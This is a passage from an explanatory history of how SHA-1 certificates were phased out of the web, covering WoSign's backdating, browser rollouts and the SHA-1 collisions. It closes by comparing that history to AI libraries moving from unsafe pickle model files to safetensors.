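Certificate Transparency gave outsiders another way to check. When a CA submits a certificate to one of the public logs, the log returns a signed timestamp. To put that timestamp inside the certificate, the CA first signs a "precertificate", a near-copy with a marker that makes browsers reject it, then sends it to the log and copies the timestamp into the final version. Other people can also submit certificates, and Google's web crawler added those it found. Rob Stradling of Comodo had built a public site, crt.sh, for searching the logged certificates.

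*More SHA-1 certs* (Bowen, 2016), posted to Mozilla's mailing list on 31 January 2016, listed four SHA-1 certificates from the previous week. Two came from a subordinate CA under Symantec and one from a subordinate CA under DigiCert. Each company replied that a customer ran its subordinate CA. Symantec's customer revoked its two certificates by 10 February. One reader asked whether CAs really did not monitor their subordinates for violations this simple.

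On 5 February another participant posted a link to every logged SHA-1 certificate with a start date in 2016. Charles Reiss went through the 16 CAs that had issued them, and they turned out to be a mixed lot:

- Two belonged to the US Defense Department and led up to a root called DST ACES CA X6. Reiss referred readers to earlier discussions of them without saying whether browsers would accept the certificates.
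- Intel's CA worked under a certificate that technically limited what it could sign. A forgery based on one of its signatures would have had the same limits, so other sites were probably in little danger.
- A Symantec CA set up for SHA-1 led to two old VeriSign roots that Mozilla had already dropped.
- Two more Symantec CAs had signed certificates that, Reiss believed, the company had reported to the Forum in January.
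- The other ten had already come up on Mozilla's list, among them CAs named after the insurer Aetna and the bank DnB NOR.

Stradling pointed out that Windows still trusted one of the two old VeriSign roots for websites, and another participant added that Microsoft had just restored trust in the other. The same certificate could therefore be harmless to Firefox users and dangerous to people whose browsers used Microsoft's list. Reiss also noticed that the results were missing a Comodo CA that used SHA-1 under a retired root. Stradling, who worked for Comodo, had marked that CA as outside the scope of the checks, and he put it back.

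In March he found a SHA-1 precertificate that Symantec had signed a few days earlier. Symantec answered that it had never issued the final certificate, and Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert argued that the ban did not cover precertificates. Andrew Ayer explained that a precertificate was still dangerous because the log publishes the CA's signature on it, and an attacker who had prepared a collision could copy that signature to a forged certificate without the precertificate marker. Symantec then found that some customers could change the hash function on an order while it was waiting for approval, and fixed this.

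People found all the certificates on these lists by searching for start dates in 2016, and that search could not find backdated certificates.

### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

WoSign, a Chinese CA, and StartCom, an Israeli one, had both voted for the ban in 2014. On 17 August 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). Google and Mozilla investigated in public with the help of outside researchers.

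One lead came from StartCom's automatic issuing service. In July a researcher had changed a single value in a request to the service and received certificates signed by WoSign instead of StartCom. The certificates used SHA-1 and had a start date of 20 December 2015.

Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, explains how the team applied such clues to two types of SHA-1 certificate that WoSign issued in late 2015. The more common type started and expired at the same time of day, to the second. The other type always expired at midnight Chinese time at the end of 29 December 2016. WoSign's staff seem to have approved this second type by hand, because the start times fell almost entirely within Chinese working hours, with a dip at lunch.

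The one large exception was 62 certificates of the second type, which all had start dates of Sunday, 20 December 2015, with times spread over all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it very unlikely that WoSign's employees had approved an unprecedented number of requests around the clock that Sunday. The pattern was consistent with software that changed a certificate's date but not its time of day.

Six of the 62 also contained log timestamps. They were extended validation certificates, for which the CA checks the company's identity, and Chrome gave these special treatment only if they had timestamps. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates. WoSign had issued 898 such certificates, and the gap was at most 51 hours in all the others. Since a CA has to obtain the timestamp before it signs the final certificate, these six start dates were false. But three of the timestamps were from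 31 December 2015, when SHA-1 was still allowed. According to *CA/WoSign Issues*, Mozilla's running list of WoSign's faults, only the other three, from 4, 5 and 18 January, prove that WoSign signed after the ban.

The evidence for the remaining 56 was circumstantial. Some had a matching SHA-256 certificate for the same site with a start date in 2016. For congfubao.com, one of the three proven cases, the matching certificate's log timestamp was 17 seconds later than the SHA-1 certificate's. If WoSign also issued the other pairs together, it was still issuing SHA-1 certificates in June 2016. Mozilla called this only a possibility.

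The counts differ slightly. According to Mozilla's report, WoSign intentionally issued 60 certificates, not counting the two the researcher obtained, while Mozilla's list of faults estimates 67 in all. In its own report, from September 2016, WoSign discussed 64. It attributed six to a software bug, said it had issued nine on 31 December, conceded the researcher's two and called the other 47 normal orders. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body, WoSign later admitted that it had backdated 64.

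### StartCom and the Australian payment company

WoSign had also bought StartCom, a change of ownership that Mozilla's rules required CAs to disclose. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed from company documents that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. WoSign at first denied that there was anything to disclose. In September 2016 it announced an "equity investment" and maintained that the two businesses were separate.

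StartCom's certificates suggested otherwise. The company closed its website from 18 to 22 December 2015 for an upgrade. From then on, its serial numbers, like WoSign's, always began with a digit from 1 to 6 when written in base 16, which would not happen with ordinary random numbers. The days on which StartCom issued fewer certificates also changed, from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

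Tyro, an Australian payment processor, had a SHA-1 certificate from GeoTrust, a Symantec brand, that expired on 7 June 2016. GeoTrust had supplied a SHA-256 replacement in May, but the day after the old certificate expired, a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in the logs. It came from StartCom, which had not supplied Tyro before, and its start date was 20 December 2015, a day when StartCom's website was closed. It had one of the new serial numbers but was issued by one of StartCom's old subordinate CAs. Mozilla knew of only one other StartCom certificate with this combination, which also belonged to Tyro.

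If the certificate had not been backdated, Tyro would have to have ordered it from an unfamiliar CA six months early, over the holidays, and then left it unused until its old one ran out. Mozilla thought it more likely that Tyro could not get a SHA-1 certificate from GeoTrust without going through the public procedure for exceptions, and went to StartCom in a hurry. WoSign eventually admitted that StartCom had wrongly issued the Tyro certificates with the approval of Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive. Wang had attended the February Forum meeting where members discussed Worldpay's request, so he knew that a CA had to ask for an exception.

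WoSign had suggested that Mozilla restrict it to the Chinese market. Mozilla answered that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as users elsewhere did. After Mozilla published its findings, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, WoSign's largest shareholder, asked browser makers to judge WoSign and StartCom separately. It also relieved Wang of his duties, SecurityWeek reported.

### What the four companies did

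| | Announced | Refuses certificates dated | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | October 2016, then a second step | From 1 December 2016 | Under one WoSign subordinate CA, only if logged by 19 September 2016 |
| Mozilla | 24 October 2016 | After 21 October 2016 | Accepted until Mozilla removed the roots, at some point after March 2017 |
| Google | 31 October 2016 | After 21 October 2016 | Only if logged or on a list of known customers, and none from September 2017 |
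| Microsoft | 8 August 2017 | After 26 September 2017 | Accepted until they expire |

All four spared at least some existing certificates. Kathleen Wilson, who made the decision for Mozilla, wondered in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (2016) whether the cut-off could be 1 October. Gervase Markham argued for a later date so that certificates people had just obtained would not become useless within months. One site owner in the discussion had a StartCom certificate dated 4 October.

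Mozilla acknowledged that it might seem odd to apply a date cut-off to a CA that had falsified dates, so it threatened to immediately and permanently stop trusting all the roots if anyone discovered further backdating. It had considered listing the domains whose old certificates would stay valid, but there were too many. Google accepted old certificates only if they met its logging rules or belonged to domains on such a list, and it warned that some honest customers' certificates would stop working in Chrome 56. It shortened the list over several releases before dropping it, according to its *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017).

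Apple (2016) judged certificates by the date they appeared in a public log, which a CA cannot change afterwards. Its first step covered only one WoSign subordinate CA, and in November a participant on Mozilla's mailing list pointed out that Apple had overlooked that CA's Chinese-language counterpart. Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in macOS* records the second step, which covered the roots of both firms. Microsoft (2017) also cited backdated SHA-1 certificates among its reasons, but it acted more than nine months after the others, and only for Windows 10.

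Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, WoSign's auditor, because the office had missed several faults that Mozilla thought it should have found. WoSign and StartCom could apply again with new roots if they underwent outside audits and logged every certificate.

Neither WoSign nor StartCom sold certificates from its own trusted roots for long. StartCom set 1 January 2018 as the end of its certificate business. It said in a statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese CA StartCom Set to Close Down*, that browser makers had given no clear sign that it could regain their trust. WoSign continued as a reseller. In a reply to Percy (2017), in *Microsoft to remove WoSign and StartCom certificates in Windows 10*, it told customers that it now sold certificates issued from other CAs' roots, so Microsoft's decision did not affect them. The sanction took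 away WoSign's ability to sign trusted certificates itself, which had endangered other people's sites.

The ban would have been much harder to enforce without public records. Mozilla's team used them to compare hundreds of WoSign certificates and to see that Tyro's new certificate had first appeared the day after its old one expired. If WoSign had been more careful, spreading the false dates over ordinary working days in December and leaving out the six certificates with timestamps, the 62 would have looked much like the rest. CAs did not have to log every certificate in 2016, so a more careful CA could have escaped notice.

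### The power of a few browser makers

Four companies put two firms out of the business of signing certificates, with no court or independent appeal involved. At Mozilla, the people who enforced the rules also gathered the evidence and proposed the penalty, and Wilson alone made the final decision. The browser makers' judgements were not wholly independent of one another, because Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, was one of the four people who signed Mozilla's report. Google also ran its own CA, so it had power over other companies in the same business.

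Mozilla published its evidence, invited corrections, and left other makers of trusted lists to decide for themselves. Its security team wrote in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that it could also distrust any other CA that showed "similar levels of deception". Mozilla had not removed Symantec for its SHA-1 errors earlier that year, but this does not show that it favoured larger CAs, because Symantec had investigated the errors when asked and had not falsified any dates.

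The power is also limited, because each company decides only for its own software, and a Firefox user could still import a replacement root by hand. Probably nobody but the browser makers could have stopped WoSign, since its auditor had not and the Forum has no regulatory power over its members. The evidence against WoSign was strong, and it admitted the main charges. A CA removed on weaker evidence could appeal only to the same few people, and its customers would probably leave before it could win.

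## The end of browser support and the first public collision

In the autumn of 2016, while Mozilla and Google were dealing with WoSign, their browsers still accepted SHA-1 certificates that CAs had issued before the ban. Microsoft had said in 2013 that Windows would refuse them from 1 January 2017, and Google and Mozilla had adopted that date. None of the three finished switching SHA-1 off by then. Chrome did so around the end of January, Firefox in late February and Microsoft's browsers in May. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision on 23 February.

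### Firefox's false start

Mozilla had tried to refuse some SHA-1 certificates a year earlier. From 1 January 2016, Firefox 43 rejected any SHA-1 certificate with a start date in 2016. According to Mozilla's *Continuing to Phase Out SHA-1 Certificates*, the rule covered subordinate CA certificates as well as the site's own. Public CAs had just stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates of both kinds, so most people noticed nothing.

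Others lost access to every https site. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) explained that these users had antivirus programs or security devices that inspect encrypted traffic. Such a product poses as each website the user visits by making a certificate for the site on the spot. The browser accepts the certificate because the user or their employer has installed the product's own root. Some of these products still used SHA-1, and every certificate they made carried the current date, so Firefox rejected them all. One user reported to Mozilla that a consumer-profiling program called Simmons Connect had broken https in Firefox since New Year's Day.

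Mozilla could not send these people a corrected version through Firefox itself, because Firefox downloads its updates over https. On 6 January Mozilla told them to download a new copy with another browser, or to change a hidden setting so that Firefox accepted all SHA-1 certificates. The new version went back to accepting SHA-1 certificates for all users. Firefox users therefore depended on CAs to obey the ban, just as people were finding the first violations in the public logs.

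Sleevi had warned in 2014 that these products might need a year and a half to change. But the ban on issuance did not apply to their makers, and Mozilla had no figures on how many Firefox users were behind one of them.

### A second attempt in stages

Mozilla changed the rule for its second attempt. Its *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (October 2016) announced that Firefox would reject a SHA-1 certificate only if it led up to a root in Mozilla's own programme. Certificates under a manually installed root would keep working, so the inspection products and companies' private networks would not be affected.

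This exemption posed little risk to the public. A certificate forged under a private CA that used SHA-1 could fool only the computers on which someone had installed that CA's root, while one forged under a public root would work in every browser that trusted the root and still accepted SHA-1. The company running the private CA could also weigh the risk for itself.

The new rule would again cut users off from all sites and from Firefox updates if a public CA had supplied their inspection device with SHA-1 certificates. Supplying them would have seriously breached the Baseline Requirements, but Mozilla wanted to check before enforcing the rule. In December 2016 it sent a sample of users a small add-on that connected to a Mozilla site and checked whether the expected certificate arrived. According to Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1*, about 2.8 million checks found the genuine root.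 Another 26 found a different root, but in each case the certificate also named the wrong site, so Firefox would have refused it anyway.

Even a sample of that size could have missed a device at a single company, so Mozilla built the same check into the add-on that turned off SHA-1. Each copy of Firefox tested its own connection before changing the setting.

Mozilla began the switch with some users of Firefox Beta, the test version, and watched for a rise in connection errors before adding more. Mozilla's *Deprecate SHA-1 to 50% of Beta Users* (2017) records the expansion to half of Beta users in early February. Mozilla then extended the change to the ordinary release. If errors had jumped, it could have stopped before most people were affected, which it could not do in January 2016.

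The engineers had scheduled the last step for the week of 20 February before the researchers announced their collision. By then, Mozilla's *Deprecate SHA-1 to 100% of Beta and Release Users* (2017) noted, error reports had not increased. When news of the collision arrived on Thursday the 23rd, a participant commented, "Good timing". All users of Firefox 51 were due to get the change the next day, but some copies did not receive this kind of update and changed only with Firefox 52 in March.

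### How much SHA-1 was left

In October 2015, SHA-1 accounted for about 10% of the certificate checks in Firefox. Mozilla later reported that its use was 3.5% in May 2016 and 0.8% in October 2016. By early 2017 it had fallen to 0.09% of connections in Firefox 50, the last version before the rollout. These measurements may not count exactly the same thing, but the share fell about a hundredfold in little more than a year, and most of the fall came before any browser refused the certificates outright.

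The ban on issuance explains much of this, because owners could no longer properly renew expiring SHA-1 certificates. Chrome's warnings had also discouraged customers from getting certificates valid into 2017, so many of the last ones probably expired in December 2016.

Measured by traffic, the public web had moved off SHA-1 certificates before the first public collision appeared. Fewer than one Firefox connection in a thousand still involved one.

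Internet scans, however, still found about 300,000 machines with SHA-1 certificates from publicly trusted roots. Around 11% of them presented revoked certificates for a single name, securelogin.arubanetworks.com. Mozilla's engineers checked the others by hand and found many back-end systems of payment processors, which browsers don't visit. Those systems could keep using SHA-1 without affecting Firefox's figures, and browsers put no pressure on their owners by refusing it.

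### Chrome 56 and the private networks

Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would show a full-page warning for SHA-1 certificates from public CAs starting with version 56, which Google planned to release to ordinary users around the end of January 2017. Because the change came with a software update, not on a set date, anyone who never updated Chrome kept a browser that accepted SHA-1. Mozilla's engineers noted that Google, too, was switching SHA-1 off for growing samples of users. They expected this to make site owners replace their certificates before Firefox refused them.

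Google was stricter than Mozilla about private CAs, but less strict than it had first intended. In December 2015 it planned to block SHA-1 certificates from private CAs as well as public ones, according to VentureBeat's *Google will drop SHA-1 encryption from Chrome by January 1, 2017*. In November 2016 it planned instead to give private networks until Chrome 57, in March 2017, and to let companies get more time by changing a setting. Chrome would then load a company's pages without marking them as secure. Google intended to remove the setting in the first release after 1 January 2019, or sooner if someone seriously broke SHA-1.

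Whalley described the setting as extra time to finish moving off SHA-1. An administrator had to turn it on, so someone in the company had to find out that SHA-1 was still in use. Firefox users in the same company would have seen no difference.

### Microsoft finishes last

Microsoft set the first firm date for ending SHA-1, but it was the last of the three to act. According to Microsoft's *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates*, Edge and Internet Explorer 11 at first only removed the lock icon from sites with SHA-1 certificates. An update on 9 May 2017, more than four months after the original deadline, stopped them from loading such sites. Microsoft said it had adjusted its plan after consulting the industry.

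Microsoft had also narrowed the plan. Older versions of Internet Explorer still accepted SHA-1 by default, as did other companies' programs that used Windows to check certificates. Certificates issued under private roots were exempt. Microsoft also retreated on software signatures, which Windows had been due to stop trusting a year before website certificates. In an advisory, Microsoft (2016) reported that it had undone a change that marked some SHA-1 signed files as untrusted.

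Rejecting SHA-1 was probably riskier for Microsoft than for Google or Mozilla. When a browser rejects a certificate, it breaks a website, but the site's owner can usually fix the problem by getting a new certificate. If Windows rejects SHA-1 everywhere, it may break programs whose makers no longer exist to update them. Microsoft still said it would eventually distrust SHA-1 throughout Windows, but gave no date.

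### The collision of 23 February 2017

Marc Stevens, of the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science (CWI), warned in 2015 that a SHA-1 collision was becoming cheap to produce. He spent more than two years producing one with a team at Google led by Elie Bursztein. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) released two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 hash.

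They found a collision of the weaker kind, with the same opening P in both files. Each file then has two special blocks of 512 bits, followed by a shared ending S:

SHA-1(P, M₁, M₂, S) = SHA-1(P, M₁′, M₂′, S)

After the shared opening, SHA-1 is in the same state for both files. The next blocks, M₁ and M₁′, differ in a few chosen places and leave the two states slightly different. The researchers searched for a pair that would leave a difference they knew how to remove. Only then could they work out the second pair, M₂ and M₂′, whose differences cancel that one and make the states equal again.

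The search is long because the attacker has little control over most of SHA-1's 80 steps. By choosing the contents of a block, the attacker can directly control how the differences spread through the first 16 steps and, with more effort, partly influence the next eight. How they spread after that depends on chance. The researchers therefore used a pattern in which further changes to the block cancel each disturbance over the next five steps, and tried blocks until one followed the pattern to the end.

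The attack took about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, or nine quintillion. Stevens and colleagues put the first phase at 6,500 years of work for one ordinary processor and the second at 110 years for one graphics card. CWI's press release (2017) gives 100 years for the second. The second phase took fewer years but more computation, because a graphics card does this kind of work much faster. Google could spread the work over several data centres. Trial and error would have needed 2^80 computations, more than 100,000 times as many. Stevens's theoretical estimate had been 2^61, about a quarter of what the real attack took, partly because graphics cards and a search spread over many sites waste some computation.

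The two PDFs show how an attacker can exploit such a small difference. Both files contain the same two pictures, and the blocks that differ change how a PDF viewer reads the image data and therefore which picture it displays. The press release gave the example of two contracts with different fees. An attacker could get a signature on the first and attach it to the second.

### Why this did not forge a certificate

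The 2017 method required both files to begin with the same data, so it could not produce two certificates for different sites. At most, it might have produced two certificates for the same holder with different public keys, like the MD5 pair of 2005.

Nobody could reuse the published blocks in a certificate, because they work only after the exact opening for which the team computed them, the beginning of a PDF file. Other people could make more colliding pairs of PDFs with very little computation by changing the pictures that followed the blocks, but an attacker who wanted a different opening had to repeat the whole computation.

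Even a forger with the stronger kind of collision would have needed a new SHA-1 signature from a public CA, which the Forum's rules no longer allowed.

### The margins

| Event | Date | Distance from the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates | 1 January 2016 | Nearly 14 months before |
| Chrome 56 | Around the end of January 2017 | About a month before |
| All users of Firefox 51 | 24 February 2017 | 1 day after |
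| Edge and Internet Explorer 11 | 9 May 2017 | 75 days after |

Only the ban on issuance took effect comfortably before the collision was announced. Symantec's withdrawn Ballot 152 would have let CAs issue SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2016, less than two months before the announcement. TSYS's certificates, issued under an exception, expired on 10 February, thirteen days before the announcement. First Data had asked for its certificates to expire on 15 March.

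An overrun of a few weeks would have done little harm, because the CA had already signed these certificates. The extension in Ballot 152 would have been more dangerous, because it would have let a forger with a secret method obtain new SHA-1 signatures from any CA willing to sell them until the last weeks of 2016.

The date of the announcement is also weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could do. Flame's makers had used an unpublished method against MD5, so the margin against a secret attacker may have been smaller than the one in the table.

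### Was it too slow?

Mozilla treated the collision as confirmation of its decision to drop SHA-1. *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017), which Mozilla published the same day, put the affected share of web traffic at well under 0.1%. NIST's *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017), published a day later, credited government and industry with "great strides" in moving to stronger hash functions. The researchers' press release was much more critical, with the subheading "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". In it, Stevens said that the industry should have learned from the attacks on MD5.

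Most of this disagreement is about which industry they meant. The press release discussed card payments, electronic documents, software distribution and Git, which many programmers use to track versions of their code. Stevens's criticism was fair for those uses. NIST had disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures after 2013, but it had no equivalent of a browser to make payment companies or software makers comply.

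For websites, his criticism is weaker but still has some merit. The press release said the move away from SHA-1 certificates began in 2015, but Microsoft had set its dates in 2013 and Chrome had begun its warnings in 2014. CAs had stopped issuing the certificates, with the exceptions already described, and almost nobody was visiting sites that used them. But on the day of the announcement, Edge and Internet Explorer 11 users could still reach a site with a SHA-1 certificate, and the only warning was a missing lock icon. The browser makers had also known since October 2015 that a collision might cost about $100,000. All three had considered a cut-off in mid-2016, about eight months before the collision, but none adopted it.

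The delay gave site owners time to replace their certificates, and Firefox's experience in January 2016 shows the harm a hasty block could do. The delay also left users less protected against a danger that, as far as anyone knows, never materialised. Whether it was worthwhile depends largely on how soon someone could have made the stronger kind of collision, a question answered three years later.

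### The chosen-prefix collision of 2020

In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin, who had worked with Stevens on the 2015 attack, published the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. Their method took about 2^63.4 computations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 2^77.1 estimated in 2012. The work took two months on 900 graphics cards. They calculated that an attacker could rent the necessary cards for about $45,000. They had paid about $75,000 because prices were higher at the time and they had wasted some of the computation.

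"SHA-1 is a Shambles" demonstrated an attack on PGP, a system for encrypting and signing messages in which users sign one another's keys. It presented two keys in different people's names whose signed data had the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature vouching for the first key also vouched for the second. An older branch of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, still made such signatures with SHA-1 by default.

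This was the kind of collision used to forge the MD5 certificate in 2008, but public CAs no longer issued the SHA-1 certificates an attacker would need to repeat the forgery. The ban on issuance had come four years before the collision, Chrome's removal of SHA-1 support almost three, and Microsoft's about two years and eight months. These margins are much larger than the ones in the table, and they are the relevant ones for certificates.

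They were not assured in advance, however. The cards that Leurent and Peyrin used had been on sale since 2016, so after that attackers were held back mainly by the lack of a method. A well-funded group with better cryptanalysts could have been ready earlier. The history of MD5 suggests that CAs would have moved slowly without the deadlines. Several were still signing with MD5 more than four years after its first public collision. If CAs had waited as long with SHA-1, they would still have been issuing SHA-1 certificates in early 2021, a year after a forgery came within reach of anyone with $45,000.

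### What remained until 2026

After 2017 the main browsers no longer accepted SHA-1 signatures on public website certificates. CAs still used SHA-1 elsewhere in the system, and the Forum took another nine years to deal with those uses.

One remaining use of SHA-1 was in the signed responses that CAs use to report whether a certificate has been revoked. A CA can sign these responses with its own key or with a separate key authorised only for that job. By 2022 the rules barred CAs from using SHA-1 to sign responses with their own keys, but still allowed it with the separate keys. The CA's own key carried the greater risk because an attacker might use a colliding signature from it to forge a certificate, whereas one from a separate key could at worst help someone pass off a revoked certificate as good.

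The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC053* set an end date for SHA-1 under the separate keys as well. All 21 CAs and all five browser and software makers that voted in January 2022 approved it. Bruce Morton of Entrust, who had opposed Chrome's warnings in 2014, endorsed the ballot.

Older uses of SHA-1 also remained. Ballot 118 had stopped CAs from issuing new SHA-1 subordinate CA certificates but had not required them to revoke existing ones. These certificates often have long lifetimes, and some were still valid in 2026. Some CAs still used SHA-1 to sign their revocation lists, which identify the certificates they have cancelled.

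In January 2026, Ryan Dickson and Chris Clements of Google's root programme proposed the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026), which prohibits SHA-1 in new revocation lists from 15 September 2026 and requires CAs to revoke every unexpired subordinate CA certificate that has a SHA-1 signature. All 26 CAs that voted supported it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The sponsors presented the ballot partly as "cyber hygiene", which seems fair because current browsers already refused a chain with a SHA-1 subordinate certificate. The old certificates therefore mattered mainly to software that had never stopped accepting SHA-1.

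The ballot left one use of SHA-1 alone. When software checks a certificate's status, an Internet standard requires it to identify the CA by a SHA-1 hash of its name and key. This hash is only a lookup label, and no one signs it to vouch for a website. In May the Forum passed matching rules for e-mail certificates.

In March, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek CA HARICA noticed that the summary table in the Baseline Requirements described the 15 September deadline only as the end of SHA-1 in certificates and revocation lists. A CA that relied on the table might have missed its duty to revoke the old certificates before that date. In *Revocation of SHA-1 subCAs*, Zacharopoulos (2026) pointed out that the rule itself requires this and offered to add it to the table.

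Three weeks after the deadline, it is not clear whether every CA met it. In the voting thread that Dickson opened, the Taiwanese CA TWCA promised to revoke its SHA-1 subordinate CA in time, but that promise and the unanimous vote are evidence only of what the CAs intended in January. CAs publish their revocations, so outsiders can check them against the list of old subordinate certificates that the sponsors attached to the ballot.

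## How AI software stopped loading unsafe model files

AI software's move away from pickle files closely resembles the retirement of SHA-1. For years developers shared trained models in this format, which can run a program on the computer of anyone who opens the file. Since 2022 the main libraries have been moving to safetensors, a format that holds only numbers, and PyTorch now restricts by default what a pickle file can do.

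### Why opening a model could run a program

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its output. To publish an open-weight model, a developer saves the weights in a file. For a long time most developers did this with pickle, a module included with the programming language Python that can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the main library for building models, used it too.

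Python's pickle format saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and Python runs those instructions when someone opens the file. Some of them import a function from the software on the computer and call it, which honest developers need for objects with unusual contents. By default, pickle will call almost any function, so whoever wrote the file can run commands on the reader's computer. The danger has been public since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

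Attackers have used unsafe model files on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest site for sharing models. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models there that stole passwords or gave an outsider remote access to the victim's machine. An intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, attacked the company's own training on a large cluster by inserting code into checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. PyTorch's developers mentioned that case when they changed their library.

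In 2015, even the weaker kind of SHA-1 collision was estimated to cost at least about $75,000, while a malicious pickle file costs almost nothing to make. Developers still used pickle for more than a decade after the first warnings because it was convenient and their tools already depended on it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes pickle's risk as acceptable while the field was young but unacceptable once sharing models became central to it.

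### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header that describes the model's tensors, the tables in which its weights are arranged. The weights follow as raw data, so software that opens the file reads numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The header is limited to 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format, according to Hugging Face.

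Safetensors files also load faster, because a program can map the numbers from disk directly into memory and read part of a model without loading the rest. This gave developers a reason to switch even if they were not worried about malicious files. By contrast, site owners who replaced SHA-1 with SHA-256 gained nothing their visitors could see, and some lost visitors who used old machines.

Switching was also easier because the weights are the same numbers in either format, so anyone can convert a model, whereas only a CA could issue a replacement certificate. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a tool Hugging Face released that converts PyTorch models automatically and proposes the new file to the model's owner.

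By April 2026 safetensors was the default format on the Hub. Version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, came out on 26 January 2026. The developer alm0stsurely, who was repairing another tool that still offered the option to save models in pickle, reports in *The Breaking Change* (2026) that version 5 removed it.

### Warnings on the Hub

Hugging Face also tried to make the remaining pickle files less dangerous. Each model's page lists the functions that its pickle files import, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. A malware scanner checks every file each time someone changes a repository, the folder that holds a model's files. If the scanner finds a file unsafe, visitors see a warning, and *Malware Scanning*, also from Hugging Face, advises the owner to remove the file. The site also shows scan results from two outside companies, JFrog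 and Protect AI.

Scanners can't always tell whether a function call is malicious, so they flag some harmless files and miss some malicious ones. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog found that code inside model weights is not always malicious. Hugging Face's scanner had marked as suspicious a language model from the flair library with more than a million downloads. To establish that it was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to inspect the file by hand and then read the library's source code. They also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One called functions missing from the scanners' lists of forbidden functions, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly.

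These warnings also put less pressure on model owners than Chrome's graded warnings put on website owners. Chrome marked certificates by hash function and expiry date, so the owner of an honest site with a long-lived SHA-1 certificate had to act. On the Hub, the owner of a harmless pickle file usually gets only a list of imports on the model's page, which gives them little reason to convert it.

### PyTorch changes its default

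PyTorch opens model files with a function called torch.load. In 2022, version 1.13 added a restricted mode named "weights_only". In this mode PyTorch still reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild plain tensors. If a file calls any other function, loading stops with an error. At first programmers had to switch the mode on themselves.

PyTorch warned from version 2.4 that the default would change. In November 2024 the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the change was in the nightly test versions and would apply from version 2.6. Files of plain weights would load as before. Files that stored a whole model as a Python object would fail, and files with certain other objects would load only after the user had approved each extra function. A programmer who trusted a file could still set "weights_only" to false to restore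 the old behaviour. PyTorch released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025 and described the new default as a security measure that breaks compatibility (PyTorch, 2025).

Kellas and colleagues tested how many models the restricted mode would block. They started with 1,500 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and could analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

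Some library makers responded by turning the restricted mode off. The flair library does this in its own loading function, because its models would otherwise fail to load. Its users are exposed to the old risk without choosing it, and many probably do not know. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users. CAs had faced similar pressure over SHA-1, since a CA that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would have lost customers to other CAs.

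### The restricted mode fails

On 18 April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that Ji'an Zhou had found a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) that let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode. The advisory, reproduced in the public software-flaw database OSV as *PyTorch* (2025), says that PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe. People who knew that ordinary loading was dangerous had switched to restricted mode for protection.

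The flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6, released eleven weeks before the flaw was disclosed, contained the fix, so people who had upgraded promptly were already safe. Programmers still on older versions were exposed even if they had turned on the restricted mode by hand, as the warnings in version 2.4 recommended. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 but does not mark it as having known attacks.

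Other projects had relied on the broken safeguard. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had earlier fixed a flaw by turning on the restricted mode. The fix did not protect anyone using PyTorch before 2.6, as vLLM's developers acknowledged in an advisory that appears in Averlon's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*.

Hugging Face responded about a week after the disclosure. *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*, a change by Cyrilvallez, made the transformers library refuse to open pickle files with older versions of PyTorch. The error message, which Hugging Face shows on the page of an app that had stopped working, tells users to upgrade to at least version 2.6 and says that the restriction does not apply to safetensors files. Users could therefore upgrade PyTorch or switch to safetensors, and both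 were safer than continuing as before.

This is the closest that AI developers came to what browser makers did in 2017. The library loaded or rejected a file based only on a version number and the file type, without checking whether the file was malicious.

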